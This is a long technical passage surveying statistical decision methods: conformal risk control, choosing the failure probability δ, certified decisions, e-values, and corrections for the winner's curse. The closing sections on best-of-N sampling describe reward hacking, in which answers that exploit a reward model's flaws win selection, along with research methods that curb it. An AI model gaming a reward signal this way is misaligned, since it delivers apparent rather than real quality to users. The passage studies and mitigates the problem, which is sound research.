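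With 99 calibration cases, losses of up to 10 and a limit of 0.5, the total calibration loss can be at most 40, or about 0.40 per case. If the loss is 1 when a set misses the truth and 0 otherwise, a limit of 0.10 allows 9 misses in 99 cases. The threshold is then the 90th smallest score, the same as in split conformal prediction, which is therefore a special case of this method. The method needs more calibration cases when rare losses can be very large. If losses can reach 100 and the limit is 0.5, it needs at least 199, even if none of them has a loss.

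Many decisions do not meet the condition on caution. When a healthy patient's set grows from "normal" alone to "normal" and COVID-19, the max-min action changes from no action to more testing, and the original loss rises from 0 to 6. Because a larger set can increase the loss, the method cannot simply use set size as its setting. The bound also holds only on average over cases, so losses may still be large in the cases where the policy takes a particular action.

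### Prediction sets or calibrated probabilities?

A prediction set does not show which of its members are more likely. Hullman and colleagues argue that this leaves a risk-neutral decision maker, who wants the highest expected utility, with no single best way to use the set. Suppose a patient's set contains "normal" and COVID-19. If the chance of "normal" is 90 percent, doing nothing has an expected utility of 9.0 and further testing has 4.4. If the chance is 10 percent, the values are 1.0 and 7.6. The max-min rule, which picks the action with the best worst-case utility, selects further testing in both cases, even though doing nothing has the higher expected utility in the first.

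Calibrated probabilities avoid this problem. A forecast is calibrated if, among all cases given the same probabilities, the outcomes occur with those frequencies. If forecasts are calibrated, treating them as exactly right and maximizing expected utility does at least as well on average as any other rule that uses only the forecasts. A decision maker who fears disasters can assign them lower utilities. For example, if only "normal" and COVID-19 are possible, someone choosing between no action and more testing would take no action only if the chance of "normal" were above 57 percent under the original table, or above 94 percent with the tenfold losses. In Wang and Dobriban's experiment with these losses, ROCP nearly matched the average loss of the rule based on calibrated forecasts but did not improve on it.

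Prediction sets are still useful when someone needs a stated probability of avoiding a bad result, or when the forecasts cannot be trusted. Neural networks often produce miscalibrated probabilities, and Hullman and colleagues note that full calibration can require an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. Split conformal prediction needs only enough cases to set one threshold. Decision calibration is weaker than full calibration, since forecasts have to be accurate only as far as accuracy affects the choice of action. Kiyani and colleagues used a version of it in their comparison.

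A doctor may also have information that the model lacks, such as what a patient said during an examination. A calibrated forecast can then mislead, because it is correct on average over patients whom the doctor can distinguish but the model cannot. The coverage level of a prediction set has the same limitation. Sets may still help by narrowing the options. In an image-labeling study by Straitouri and Rodriguez, people were more accurate when they had to choose a label from the set.

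## How small should the failure probability be?

Lower confidence bounds, ambiguity sets and conformal sets all convert a failure probability δ into an amount of caution, but the user has to supply δ, and this choice can change the decision. In the running example, option A has an average reward of 0.60 over 1,000 trials and option B has 0.72 over 100. Hoeffding's inequality gives these lower bounds:

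| δ | Lower bound for A | Lower bound for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.557 | 0.584 | B |
| 0.01 | 0.549 | 0.557 | B |
| 0.001 | 0.538 | 0.525 | A |
| 0.000001 | 0.515 | 0.451 | A |

The switch comes at a δ of about 0.0042. Theorems about coverage cannot settle which row to use, because they hold for every δ.

The widths grow slowly, in proportion to √ln(2/δ). Making δ 50,000 times smaller, from 0.05 to one in a million, only doubles them. The choice still changes because B's width is more than three times A's, so a smaller δ worsens B's bound more.

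### Tying δ to the sample size

The regret bound for the LCB rule holds only when the confidence intervals hold. They fail with probability at most δ, and the loss can then be as large as the gap between the best and worst options, which is at most 1 if average rewards lie between 0 and 1. The expected regret is therefore at most the estimation error plus δ. A smaller δ reduces the second term but increases the first.

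Xiao and colleagues pick the δ that makes the two terms equal. Using their bound for pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules alike, they solve

δ = √(32 ln(k/δ) / n_min),

where k is the number of options and n_min is the number of trials of the least-tried one. With two options, δ is about 0.013 when n_min is a million and 0.098 when it is 10,000. In the running example n_min is 100 and δ is 0.61, which selects B. The resulting regret bound is above 1, so it gives no information.

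Rashidinejad and colleagues set δ = 1/N, which is 0.0009 for the 1,100 trials in the example and leads to selecting A. Both settings are sound for their purpose of showing how fast regret falls as data accumulate. Replacing 1/N with 1/N² widens the intervals by at most 41 percent and doesn't change the rate at which regret falls. Regret theory is therefore a rough guide to how δ should shrink as the sample grows, but it doesn't determine the right δ for a particular data set.

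### Requirements and conventions

In safety-constrained learning, the user states δ as a requirement. Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed Seldonian algorithms in 2019, in which the user defines the behavior to avoid and the largest acceptable probability, δ, that the algorithm returns a solution with that behavior. A typical version selects a candidate on one part of the data and tests it on the rest, using a high-confidence bound. If the candidate fails, the algorithm reports that it found no solution.

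Suppose a candidate must have a success rate of at least 0.50 and succeeds in 60 percent of the test cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, it needs about 150 cases to pass at δ = 0.05, 345 at 0.001 and 691 at one in a million. A very small δ therefore requires fairly few additional cases when outcomes are bounded and the candidate has some margin. The user still needs a reason for choosing a particular δ, because the algorithm only enforces it.

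Applied statisticians usually choose the failure probability by convention. A standard test of a new medical treatment allows a 5 percent chance of adopting it when it is no better than the old one, and a 20 percent chance of rejecting it when it is better by some stated amount. Manski (2019) objects in *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions* that these error rates are fixed without regard to the losses at stake.

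His example is a cancer for which the existing treatment gives patients one year to live on average. A new treatment gives either four months or five years. The regret is the probability of a wrong choice multiplied by the life expectancy lost.

| Chance of wrongly adopting / wrongly rejecting | Regret if the old treatment is better | Regret if the new one is better |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 20% | 12 days | 292 days |
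| 20% / 5% | 49 days | 73 days |

The conventional test allows a higher probability of the error that loses four years than of the error that loses eight months. Swapping the two probabilities reduces the maximum regret from 292 days to 73.

The same problem arises when the possible effects are not known in advance. Manski describes a calculation for a trial with 145 patients per treatment, where each patient either recovers or does not. Choosing the treatment with the higher recovery rate has a maximum regret of 0.01, compared with 0.05 for a standard test at the 5 percent level. The test does worse because it keeps the old treatment unless the evidence against it is strong. The LCB rule with Hoeffding widths avoids this in a balanced trial because both treatments have the same width, so the rule picks the one with the higher average at every δ.

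Manski also expects it would be productive to stop fixing the coverage level of confidence sets in advance when using them for decisions. He leaves open how such sets affect welfare.

### Certified decisions

Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, make the link between confidence and decisions explicit. A certified decision is a pair consisting of an action a and a number R, both computed from the data, such that

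P(loss of a ≤ R) ≥ 1 − δ

for every data distribution and parameter value that the model allows. R is the certificate. If loss is 1 minus the success rate, option B at δ = 0.05 has a certificate of 1 − 0.584 = 0.416.

An action's largest loss over a confidence set is a certificate, because the true loss can exceed it only when the set misses the true parameter. This holds no matter how the user chose the action. The max-min rule picks the action with the lowest certificate.

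The converse also holds, by essentially the argument Kiyani and colleagues used for conformal sets. For any certified decision, the parameter values at which the loss of action a is at most R form a confidence set with coverage at least 1 − δ. The max-min rule over that set gives a certificate no higher than R, apart from an arbitrarily small error when no action attains the minimum.

The result rules out some common procedures, such as always recommending the option with the highest average and reporting that option's own lower bound. At δ = 0.001, an analyst who does this recommends B with a guaranteed success rate of 0.525, while the LCB rule uses the same intervals to select A with a guaranteed rate of 0.538. The LCB rule's guarantee is never worse on any data set.

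But the theorem does not specify which confidence set to use. Andrews and Chen point out that picking the option with the highest average is itself a max-min rule if every option's interval has the same width. In the running example, a common width of 0.122 is valid at δ = 0.05 and guarantees 0.598 for B. With equal widths, the rule picks B at every δ, so the switch at 0.0042 depends on the shape of the confidence set as well as on δ.

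The definition of loss matters too. Suppose a job-training program has an estimated benefit of 1 unit per person, with normally distributed error and a standard error of 1. If loss is the negative of the benefit, a planner following the max-min rule approves the program only when the lower confidence bound on the benefit is above zero. The planner therefore rejects the program at δ = 0.05, where the bound is 1 − 1.645 = −0.645, but approves it at δ = 0.20, where the bound is 1 − 0.84 = 0.16.

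Now suppose that loss is regret and the interval is two-sided, from 1 − c to 1 + c. Rejecting the program could forgo a benefit of up to 1 + c, while approving it could do harm of at most c − 1. Approval therefore has the smaller maximum regret at every δ. Only the certificate, c − 1, depends on δ, and it is 1.96 − 1 = 0.96 at δ = 0.05.

Andrews and Chen apply the theory to language-model routing and to a Seattle-area housing experiment. The experiment helped low-income families move to neighborhoods with high estimated upward mobility for children, roughly the top third of census tracts. The estimates were noisy, and the benefit also depended on where families moved from and to. If families start where voucher holders actually lived and spread evenly over the recommended tracts, the 95 percent certificate guarantees an average gain of 4.0 income percentiles.

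If families may instead cluster in the worst of the recommended tracts, the certificate stays positive only when they spread over at least 45 percent of the recommended tracts. Families in the experiment moved to 46 of 132 tracts, about 35 percent, and at that level the certificate is slightly negative. All of these results use δ = 0.05, so whether the program passes depends on the assumption about where families move.

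### Putting a price on δ

A certificate becomes useful when someone has to decide whether to follow a recommendation. Andrews and Chen consider a decision maker with a safe default that has a known loss C, where all losses lie between 0 and 1. The decision maker adopts the recommended action only if its certificate R is at most C. Then

expected loss ≤ C + δ(1 − C).

If the certificate holds, anyone who adopts has a loss of at most R, which is at most C, and anyone who does not adopt has a loss of exactly C. The certificate fails with probability at most δ, in which case the loss can be as high as 1, which is 1 − C more than the default.

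With C = 0.2, the bound on expected loss is 0.24 at δ = 0.05 and 0.208 at δ = 0.01, so the stricter level lowers it by 0.032. A decision maker who will accept at most 0.01 above the default can solve δ(1 − C) = 0.01 to get δ = 0.0125. This still requires judgment, but an amount of loss is easier to compare with the stakes than a probability is.

A useless analyst can reach this bound. Suppose the analyst always recommends an action with a loss of 1, and reports a certificate of 0 with probability δ and a certificate of 1 otherwise. The certificates are valid because they fail only with probability δ. The decision maker adopts the action exactly when the certificate fails, so the expected loss is C + δ(1 − C).

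The guarantee can be much stronger with a better analyst. Andrews and Chen show that the expected loss is also at most δ plus the average of the smaller of R and C. If δ is 0.05, C is 0.2 and R is almost always about 0.05, the bound is roughly 0.10 instead of 0.24.

The drawback of a small δ is that it raises certificates, so the decision maker rejects more recommendations. Suppose the default in the running example succeeds 55 percent of the time, so C = 0.45.

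| δ | Certificate of the chosen option | Decision | Possible expected loss above C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.416 | Adopt B | 0.0275 |
| 0.01 | 0.443 | Adopt B | 0.0055 |
| 0.001 | 0.462 | Keep the default | 0.00055 |

The last column is δ(1 − C). Lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.001 removes about 0.005 of possible expected loss, but the decision maker gives up B. If B's true success rate is near its average of 0.72, giving it up raises the loss from 0.28 to 0.45.

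A decision maker who cares only about the worst case would never adopt, because the bound is always above C. Andrews and Chen therefore also study a decision maker who minimizes a weighted average of the worst-case expected loss and the expected loss under their own beliefs. With equal weights, adopting when R is at most C beats never adopting if the decision maker's expected gain from this rule exceeds δ(1 − C). For C = 0.2, the expected gain must exceed 0.04 at δ = 0.05, or 0.008 at δ = 0.01. But lowering δ also makes adoption rarer, which reduces the expected gain. Finding the best δ this way requires beliefs about how good the recommendations are, and the certificate was meant to avoid the need for such beliefs.

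### Heavy tails and unbounded losses

If losses can reach M instead of 1, the adoption bound becomes C + δ(M − C). With C = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.24 for M = 1, 0.69 for M = 10 and 5.19 for M = 100. Keeping it at 0.24 when M = 100 requires a δ of about 0.0004. If losses have no upper limit, no positive δ gives a bound, because a certificate limits how often the loss exceeds R but not by how much.

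Heavy tails in the data also make the required penalty grow faster as δ shrinks. With Gaussian or lighter tails, a penalty multiplier of √(2 ln(1/δ)) is enough for one option. If the user knows only the standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality gives a multiplier of √(1/δ − 1) for the ordinary average, and for some distributions with rare, very large values the multiplier must be nearly that large.

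| δ | Gaussian or lighter tails | Known standard deviation, ordinary average | Known standard deviation, median of group averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.001 | 3.7 | 32 | 15 |
| 0.000001 | 5.3 | 1,000 | 21 |

The estimate in the last column comes from splitting the data into about 8 ln(1/δ) groups, averaging each group and taking the median of the averages. A few extreme values can distort only a few of these averages, so the multiplier again grows like √ln(1/δ), though with a larger constant. The number of groups depends on δ, so the analyst has to choose δ before computing the estimate.

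### Choosing the level after seeing the data

Ordinary guarantees also require the user to fix δ without looking at the results. A p-value is the smallest level at which a test would reject a hypothesis, so it depends on the results and should not be treated as the level of the test. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* describes a common form of this mistake, in which analysts report the smallest of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 at which the result is significant. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (2025) explains that the standard theory offers no remedy if the level chosen in advance gives an uninteresting result.

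*Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2022) shows what can go wrong when a decision depends on how small the p-value is. A government may vaccinate people over 60, people over 40 or everyone. If the vaccine is not effective enough, these actions have losses of 20, 100 and 500, and the government wants its expected loss in that case to be at most 1. It takes the most drastic action for which the p-value times the loss is at most 1, so the p-value cutoffs are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002.

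When the hypothesis is true, an exact p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected loss is therefore

0.04 × 20 + 0.008 × 100 + 0.002 × 500 = 2.6,

which is more than twice the limit. Adding more actions can make it grow without bound. The rule also fails if there are only two actions but officials decide which drastic action to consider after seeing the data. In one such case, Grünwald finds an expected loss of 3.

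E-values solve this problem. An e-value is a nonnegative number computed from the data whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. It is like the payoff of a fair one-dollar bet against the hypothesis, so a large e-value is evidence that the hypothesis is false. The government takes the most drastic action whose loss is at most the e-value times its limit of 1. The loss then never exceeds the e-value, so the expected loss is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. This holds for any menu of actions, no matter who chose it.

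The same reasoning lets a user choose δ after seeing the data and reject the hypothesis if the e-value is at least 1/δ. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) gives the guarantee that the ratio of the actual error rate to the chosen δ is at most 1 on average, though the error rate at a particular level can still exceed that level. If the user instead picks the smallest of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 that the p-value does not exceed, the average ratio is 0.04/0.05 + 0.009/0.01 + 0.001/0.001 = 2.7.

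E-values are not needed when there are two possible decisions and the losses do not depend on the data; *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) notes that p-values are safe in that case. But *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (2023) shows that when the level δ is chosen after seeing the data, every test that cannot be improved amounts to comparing an e-value with 1/δ.

This freedom requires stronger evidence. For a normally distributed estimate, an ordinary one-sided test at δ = 0.05 needs a result 1.64 standard errors above the hypothesized value. A standard e-value, the likelihood ratio against one specific alternative, needs at least 2.45 to reach the corresponding threshold of 20, which takes more than twice as much data. The analyst must also choose the alternative in advance. An e-value that uses the best alternative for δ = 0.05 needs 4.05 standard errors at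 δ = 0.001, compared with 3.72 for one designed for that level. Grünwald adds that statisticians have not yet developed e-values for many problems that have established p-values.

### Certificates without a failure probability

Grünwald (2023) extends e-values to decisions with what he calls the e-posterior. The analyst computes an e-value E(θ) against each possible parameter value θ, and chooses the action that minimizes

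R = the largest value over θ of loss(a, θ) / E(θ).

A confidence set ignores every parameter value outside it, whereas the e-posterior still counts an implausible value but divides its loss by the e-value against it. Suppose adopting a drug has a loss of 0.1 if it is safe and 1,000 if it is harmful, and the default has a loss of 5. The e-value is 1 against "safe" and 100 against "harmful". At δ = 0.05, the confidence set excludes "harmful" because 100 is above the threshold of 1/δ = 20, so the certified bound on the loss from adopting is 0.1. The e-posterior reduces the loss of 1,000 to 10, which is still above 5, so the decision maker keeps the default. If the loss from a harmful drug were 100, it would be reduced to 1, and the decision maker would adopt the drug.

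By construction, the true loss divided by R is at most the e-value against the true parameter, so the expected value of this ratio is at most 1. Grünwald notes that poorly chosen e-values make the bounds loose but still valid. *The E-measure* (2026) argues that his bound is looser than necessary because it relies on a version of Markov's inequality, and derives a stronger bound.

Andrews and Chen prove that adopting only when R is at most C gives an expected loss of at most 2C, even if losses are unbounded. The loss is at most C times the ratio of loss to R when the decision maker adopts, and C otherwise. It therefore never exceeds C times the larger of that ratio and 1, and the larger of the two averages at most 2. For C = 0.2 the bound is 0.40, well above the bound of 0.24 available at δ = 0.05 when losses cannot exceed 1.

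They also give a version with a tighter guarantee, which divides each loss by 1 + γE(θ) instead of E(θ). The expected loss is then at most (1 + γ)C, so γ = 0.2 brings the bound for C = 0.2 back to 0.24. This version is also more cautious about harm in the drug example. A harmful outcome with a loss of 200 counts as 2 under the original rule, which adopts the drug, but as 200/21, or about 9.5, under the new one, which keeps the default. The user has to choose γ instead of δ.

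## How much should caution grow with the number of options compared?

In the running example, the LCB rule with δ = 0.05 selects option B when A and B are the only candidates. If an analyst adds options that are plainly worse than both, each addition widens every interval because the union bound splits δ among more options. At 24 options the rule switches to A, even though the analyst has learned nothing new about A or B.

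The extra caution is a response to the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler described in 2006. An option is more likely to win when its error is large and positive, so the winner's estimate is too high on average even if every estimate is unbiased. The table shows the size of the effect for equally good options whose estimates have independent, normal errors with the same standard error. Both columns are in standard errors.

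| Options | Average overestimate of the winner | Multiplier for 95 percent lower bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.58 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.29 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.89 |

The multipliers come from the union bound, or Bonferroni correction, with a failure probability of 0.05/k for each of k options. Using 1.64 for the winner of ten equal options would give a bound that is too high 40 percent of the time, and with 100 options this rises to more than 99 percent. The correct multiplier grows slowly, though. Going from 100 options to 1,000 adds only 0.6 standard errors.

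### Correcting the report without changing the choice

Subtracting the same amount from every option's estimated value doesn't change which option ranks first. Someone who must pick one of 100 equally well-measured options therefore gets a less inflated forecast from this correction, but still picks the same option. The equal-width intervals that Andrews and Chen describe have this effect.

The correction can still change a decision when there is an outside default. Suppose the best of ten new web page designs beats the current page, whose performance is well known, by an estimated 2 standard errors. We would approve the new design with a multiplier of 1.64 but reject it with 2.58. The correction can also change which option wins if some estimates are noisier than others, as with A and B.

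### How many options really compete?

When errors are correlated, basing caution only on the number of options makes it greater than necessary. If 100 forecasting models all take the same test, an unusually easy set of questions raises all their scores without favoring any model. For 100 options with independent errors, the exact 95 percent multiplier is 3.28, almost the same as the union bound gives. The exact multiplier falls to about 3.0 if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, and to about 2.4 at a correlation of 0.9, but the union bound stays the same because it doesn't account for correlation.

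Options with almost no chance of being the best also add to the count, but Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, propose a "zoom correction" that mostly disregards them. The method tests every possible list of true means against the recorded estimates. A list passes if each estimate is within r of its supposed mean, or within half the option's gap to the best mean in the list if that is larger. The method uses the smallest r for which a true list would pass with probability at least 1 − δ. An option far behind the leader is allowed such a wide error that its estimate almost never exceeds it, so the option accounts for almost none of the failure probability. The winner's confidence interval is the set of values that its mean takes in the lists that pass.

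Suppose 100 estimates have equal standard errors, two of them nearly tie for first place, and the other 98 are at least 20 standard errors behind. A two-sided 95 percent interval that corrects for all 100 options extends 3.48 standard errors on each side. With the zoom correction, the interval extends 2.24, the same as for a comparison of two options. If a single option were that far ahead of the rest, its interval would extend 1.96, the same as with no correction. Simply dropping the 98 weak options after seeing the data would not guarantee 95 percent coverage.

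An earlier method, by Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, uses the distribution of the winner's estimate given that it won. This can produce extremely wide intervals when several options are close, so their hybrid version limits the width with simultaneous bounds. The hybrid requires approximately normal errors with a known or estimable covariance, while the zoom correction allows any dependence between the errors if the user can bound each one. Both methods still select the option with the highest estimate and correct only what the analyst reports about it.

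### Menus too large to count

A portfolio problem has infinitely many options, so dividing δ by their number is impossible. The optimizer's curse is still finite, because it depends on how freely the decision can adapt to the data. Suppose we estimate the means of D independent quantities, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the loss is the total squared error. With n records, the sample averages have an expected loss of D(1 − 1/n) on the recorded data and D(1 + 1/n) on new data. The loss on the recorded data is therefore lower on average by 2D/n, which is 0.2 for 10 quantities and 100 records.

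Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) generalize this kind of correction to many optimization methods in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*. Their criterion extends the Akaike Information Criterion, a standard tool for comparing statistical models, and uses a formula to estimate how much the recorded loss understates a decision's true loss. It requires solving the optimization problem only once, while leave-one-out cross-validation removes the same bias by solving it once for each of the n data points. Five-fold cross-validation needs only five solves but tends to overestimate the loss, because each solution uses only four fifths of the data.

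The correction differs between decision rules, so it can change which one the user picks. In one experiment, a 40-asset portfolio problem with 100 records, the task was to choose the radius of a chi-square ambiguity set. The uncorrected average loss is always lowest at a radius of zero, because that solution minimizes it by definition. The true best radius was 1/n, or 0.01, and the corrected criterion followed the true loss closely enough to find it. But the criterion corrects an average and doesn't provide a certificate, and users need to know the structure of the cost function and decision rule to compute it.

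Shrinkage is an older remedy that moves each estimate toward the average of all the options. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, use the version

shrunken estimate = a × estimate + (1 − a) × overall average, where a = V / (V + squared standard error),

and V is the estimated variance of the true values across options. If the overall average is 0.50 and the true values have a standard deviation of 0.03, A's 0.60 shrinks to 0.579 and B's 0.72 to 0.568, so A wins. With a standard deviation of 0.05, B wins by 0.622 to 0.591. The number of options does not appear in the formula, because the method relies on the spread of true values, which acts as a prior. With few options, that spread is hard to estimate.

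### Choosing the multiplier from the largest error

Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, use the correction to make the choice as well as to report its value. They start with an estimate and standard error for each policy, where the estimates are approximately normal. Their penalty multiplier q is the 1 − δ quantile of

the largest value over policies of (estimate − true value) / standard error.

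Subtracting q standard errors from each policy's estimate gives lower bounds that all hold at once exactly when the largest error across policies, measured in standard errors, is at most q. This happens with probability about 1 − δ. To find q, the analyst simulates normal errors with the estimated correlations, records the largest one in each simulation and takes the 1 − δ quantile of those maxima. Correlation between policies therefore lowers q automatically. The analyst then selects the policy with the highest lower bound and reports that bound as its certificate.

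They also bound the regret for any multiplier z. With probability at least about 1 − 2δ,

regret ≤ s_best × (q_best + z) + s_max × max(q − z, 0).

Here s_best is the standard error of the best policy, s_max is the largest standard error on the menu, and q_best is the same quantile as q but computed for the best policy alone, which is 1.64 at δ = 0.05. The last term accounts for the chance that the penalty is too small for the policy the rule chose. It disappears once z reaches q.

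Suppose there are 100 policies with independent errors, the best has a standard error of 0.1, and the noisiest has a standard error of 1. Picking the highest estimate (z = 0) gives a regret bound of 3.45, while penalizing with z = q = 3.28 gives 0.49. If the best policy is also the noisiest, both bounds are 4.93. The penalty never makes the bound worse, but these are upper limits, so the penalized rule can still do worse than picking the highest estimate on a particular problem, as it does in some of Xiao and colleagues' simulations.

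### An application to public spending

Chernozhukov and colleagues apply the rule to the marginal value of public funds, the benefit to recipients per dollar of net government cost. They use 14 US programs with estimates from randomized trials, grouped into programs aimed at adults over 25 and programs aimed at younger people. Within each group, the government can split its budget in any proportions. The results below use δ = 0.05.

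| | Highest estimate | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Adult programs: allocation | All to an employment program with wrap-around services | 97% to Medicaid for single adults, 3% to job training |
| Adult programs: estimated value | 1.39 | 1.17 |
| Adult programs: lower bound | −2.14 | 1.04 |
| Youth programs: allocation | All to Head Start | 51% to Head Start, 49% to a Wisconsin college grant |
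| Youth programs: estimated value | 1.84 | 1.64 |
| Youth programs: lower bound | 0.48 | 0.76 |

The employment program's estimate has a standard error of 1.11, compared with 0.04 for Medicaid. Its estimated advantage is only 0.23, much smaller than the difference between those standard errors. The two leading youth programs both have noisy estimates, but their errors are independent, so splitting the money between them reduces the standard error from 0.47 for Head Start alone to about 0.30.

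The multipliers are only about 3.2 for the eight adult programs and 2.9 for the six youth programs, even though the menu contains infinitely many allocations. A union bound over the individual programs would give 2.5 and 2.4, so allowing every mixture adds about 0.7 standard errors to the penalty for the adult programs and 0.5 for the youth programs. The increase is this small because the errors of all mixtures come from the errors of the same few programs.

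The four youth programs that receive no money still lower the certified value. If the analyst had decided in advance to consider only Head Start and the college grant, the multiplier would have been about 2.1 and the certified value about 1.02 instead of 0.76. Chernozhukov and colleagues also develop a two-step rule that addresses this problem by first screening out clearly inferior policies.

The certificates cover only sampling error. Chernozhukov and colleagues inferred the standard errors from published ranges, some of which are asymmetric or reflect adjustments other than sampling error. They assumed the studies' errors were independent. They also accepted the original studies' assumptions, although other ways of forecasting lifetime earnings give higher values for early childhood education.

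### When does correction help the decision maker?

Berman and colleagues point out that "correcting the winner" can mean different things. Suppose the winning treatment has an estimate of 12 and a true value of 9, while the best treatment has a true value of 10. The estimate is 3 too high as a forecast of the chosen treatment's value and 2 too high as an estimate of the best available value. The difference of 1 is the regret. It depends only on which treatment the decision maker picks, so improving the forecast does not reduce it.

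They compared corrections in simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants, running 20,000 simulations for each setting. One correction, cross-fitting, picks the winner on half of the data, estimates its value on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. Cross-fitting reduced both kinds of bias the most when the treatments were equally good. When the treatments differed slightly, by 0.2 standard deviations of the outcome, it was still best for forecasting the chosen treatment's value, but a bootstrap correction was better for estimating the best available value. When the difference was 0.8 standard deviations, the uncorrected estimate had the least bias. To minimize regret, they recommend picking the treatment with the highest average whenever the treatments differ.

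This last result does not contradict Chernozhukov and colleagues. Berman and colleagues gave both treatments the same number of participants and the same outcome variance, so the averages had equal standard errors, and a penalty based on those known errors would not have changed the winner. Corrections that split the data can even increase regret, because they base the choice on fewer observations.

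Removing bias can also make an estimate more variable. A company testing a change to a well-tuned product may then fail to show that the new version is better, and so reject a real improvement. Berman and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the correction to suit the decision. For confidence intervals, they propose a method that first tests whether the leading treatments are tied and uses a different critical value if they appear to be. In their simulations, it kept its stated coverage in every case, while resampling methods were sensitive to settings that theory does not determine.

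### Choosing between language models

Andrews and Chen compare several of these methods on model routing, the task of deciding which language model should answer a query. Each method uses noisy estimates of the models' quality to recommend a model and produce a certificate. Andrews and Chen find that a model with a lower but more precise estimate sometimes gives a better guarantee than the model with the highest estimate. For example, suppose one of ten models answered 88 percent of 50 test queries correctly and another answered 80 percent of 1,000. With a multiplier of 2.58 on the standard error, their lower bounds are about 76 and 77 percent.

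The errors in this example come from the limited number of test queries. More queries would reduce them, and the standard errors show roughly how large they are. Neither is true when a program scores answers with an imperfect model of quality and searches for the highest-scoring one.

### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling is a common way to get better answers from a language model. The model generates N answers to a question, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. The number of options compared depends on how much computation the user is willing to pay for.

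Ordinary noise in the scores would not make a large N harmful. Suppose answer quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each score is the quality plus an independent normal error with the same standard deviation. The highest-scoring of N answers then has an average quality of 1.09 for N = 10, 1.77 for N = 100 and 2.29 for N = 1,000. Its score is on average about twice its quality, which is the optimizer's curse, but its quality still rises with N.

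Now suppose half of all answers are correct and score 0.9, and nearly all the wrong ones score 0.1. One answer in a thousand is wrong but scores 1 because it has a feature that the reward model overvalues. The chance that best-of-N returns a correct answer is then as follows.

| Answers sampled | Chance that the selected answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

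A sample of ten answers nearly always includes a correct one, but a sample of a thousand usually also includes a misleading one, which always gets the highest score and is chosen. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimization. Subtracting a larger constant from every score would not help, and neither would scoring the same answers again.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that this can happen even if the reward model is accurate on typical answers. Let ε² be its mean squared error on answers that the language model ordinarily produces. For rewards between 0 and 1, the regret of best-of-N is at most of the order of

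C ln(1/ε) / N + ε√N.

C measures how well the language model covers good answers, much like C* in a bandit. If the ideal answer makes up 1 percent of the samples, C is 100. The first term falls as N grows because a good answer is more likely to be among the samples. The second term rises because selection can make any answer up to N times as common, including answers the reward model scores incorrectly. For any N above a small constant, Huang and colleagues construct a problem on which the regret is at least on the order of ε√N, up to logarithmic factors.

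With C fixed, even the best N gives regret of order ε^(2/3) on some problems, whereas the best possible rate is ε. When ε is 0.01, these are 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. Best-of-N achieves the rate ε if N is well tuned and the ideal policy gives each answer at most a fixed multiple of its probability under the language model. However, the ideal N can differ between questions, and the user has no direct way to find it.

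### Separating caution from the number of samples

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative that sets caution with a parameter β instead of N. It reweights each answer in proportion to

max(score − λ, 0) / β,

where the algorithm chooses λ so that the weights average 1 over the samples. It then draws new answers one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. A high score makes an answer more likely to be returned, but the weight has a ceiling of about 1/β for rewards between 0 and 1. A rare answer with an inflated score therefore stays rare.

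In the example above, β = 0.1 gives λ = 0.70. The misleading answers have a weight of 3 and make up 0.3 percent of the output, while 99.7 percent is correct. This holds for any sufficiently large N. With β = 1, the method is too cautious and only 70 percent of the output is correct. With β = 0.0005, it is too greedy and 80 percent is correct.

Huang and colleagues prove that their method reaches the best possible rate when β is about ε/√C. That value doesn't depend on N, so in this setting caution should grow with the reward model's error, not with the amount of search. But users rarely know ε or C, so they have to tune β. In experiments on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while the new method's accuracy hardly ever declined.

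### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this method too conservative because it restrains all unusual answers whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. They subtract a separate penalty from each answer's score. To compute it, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The penalty is proportional to the network's squared prediction error, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar answers.

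They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, for N up to 512. The prediction network was trained only on GSM8K answers, so the other two benchmarks, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, also tested it on unfamiliar kinds of questions. The table gives the best accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
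| Reward alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline, and the reward still added some useful information. On the two harder benchmarks, users would have done better to ignore the reward model. Yu and colleagues attribute this to misleading patterns that the reward model learned in training and that dominate its scores on unfamiliar problems. Adding a penalty reduces the damage but can't make such scores informative.

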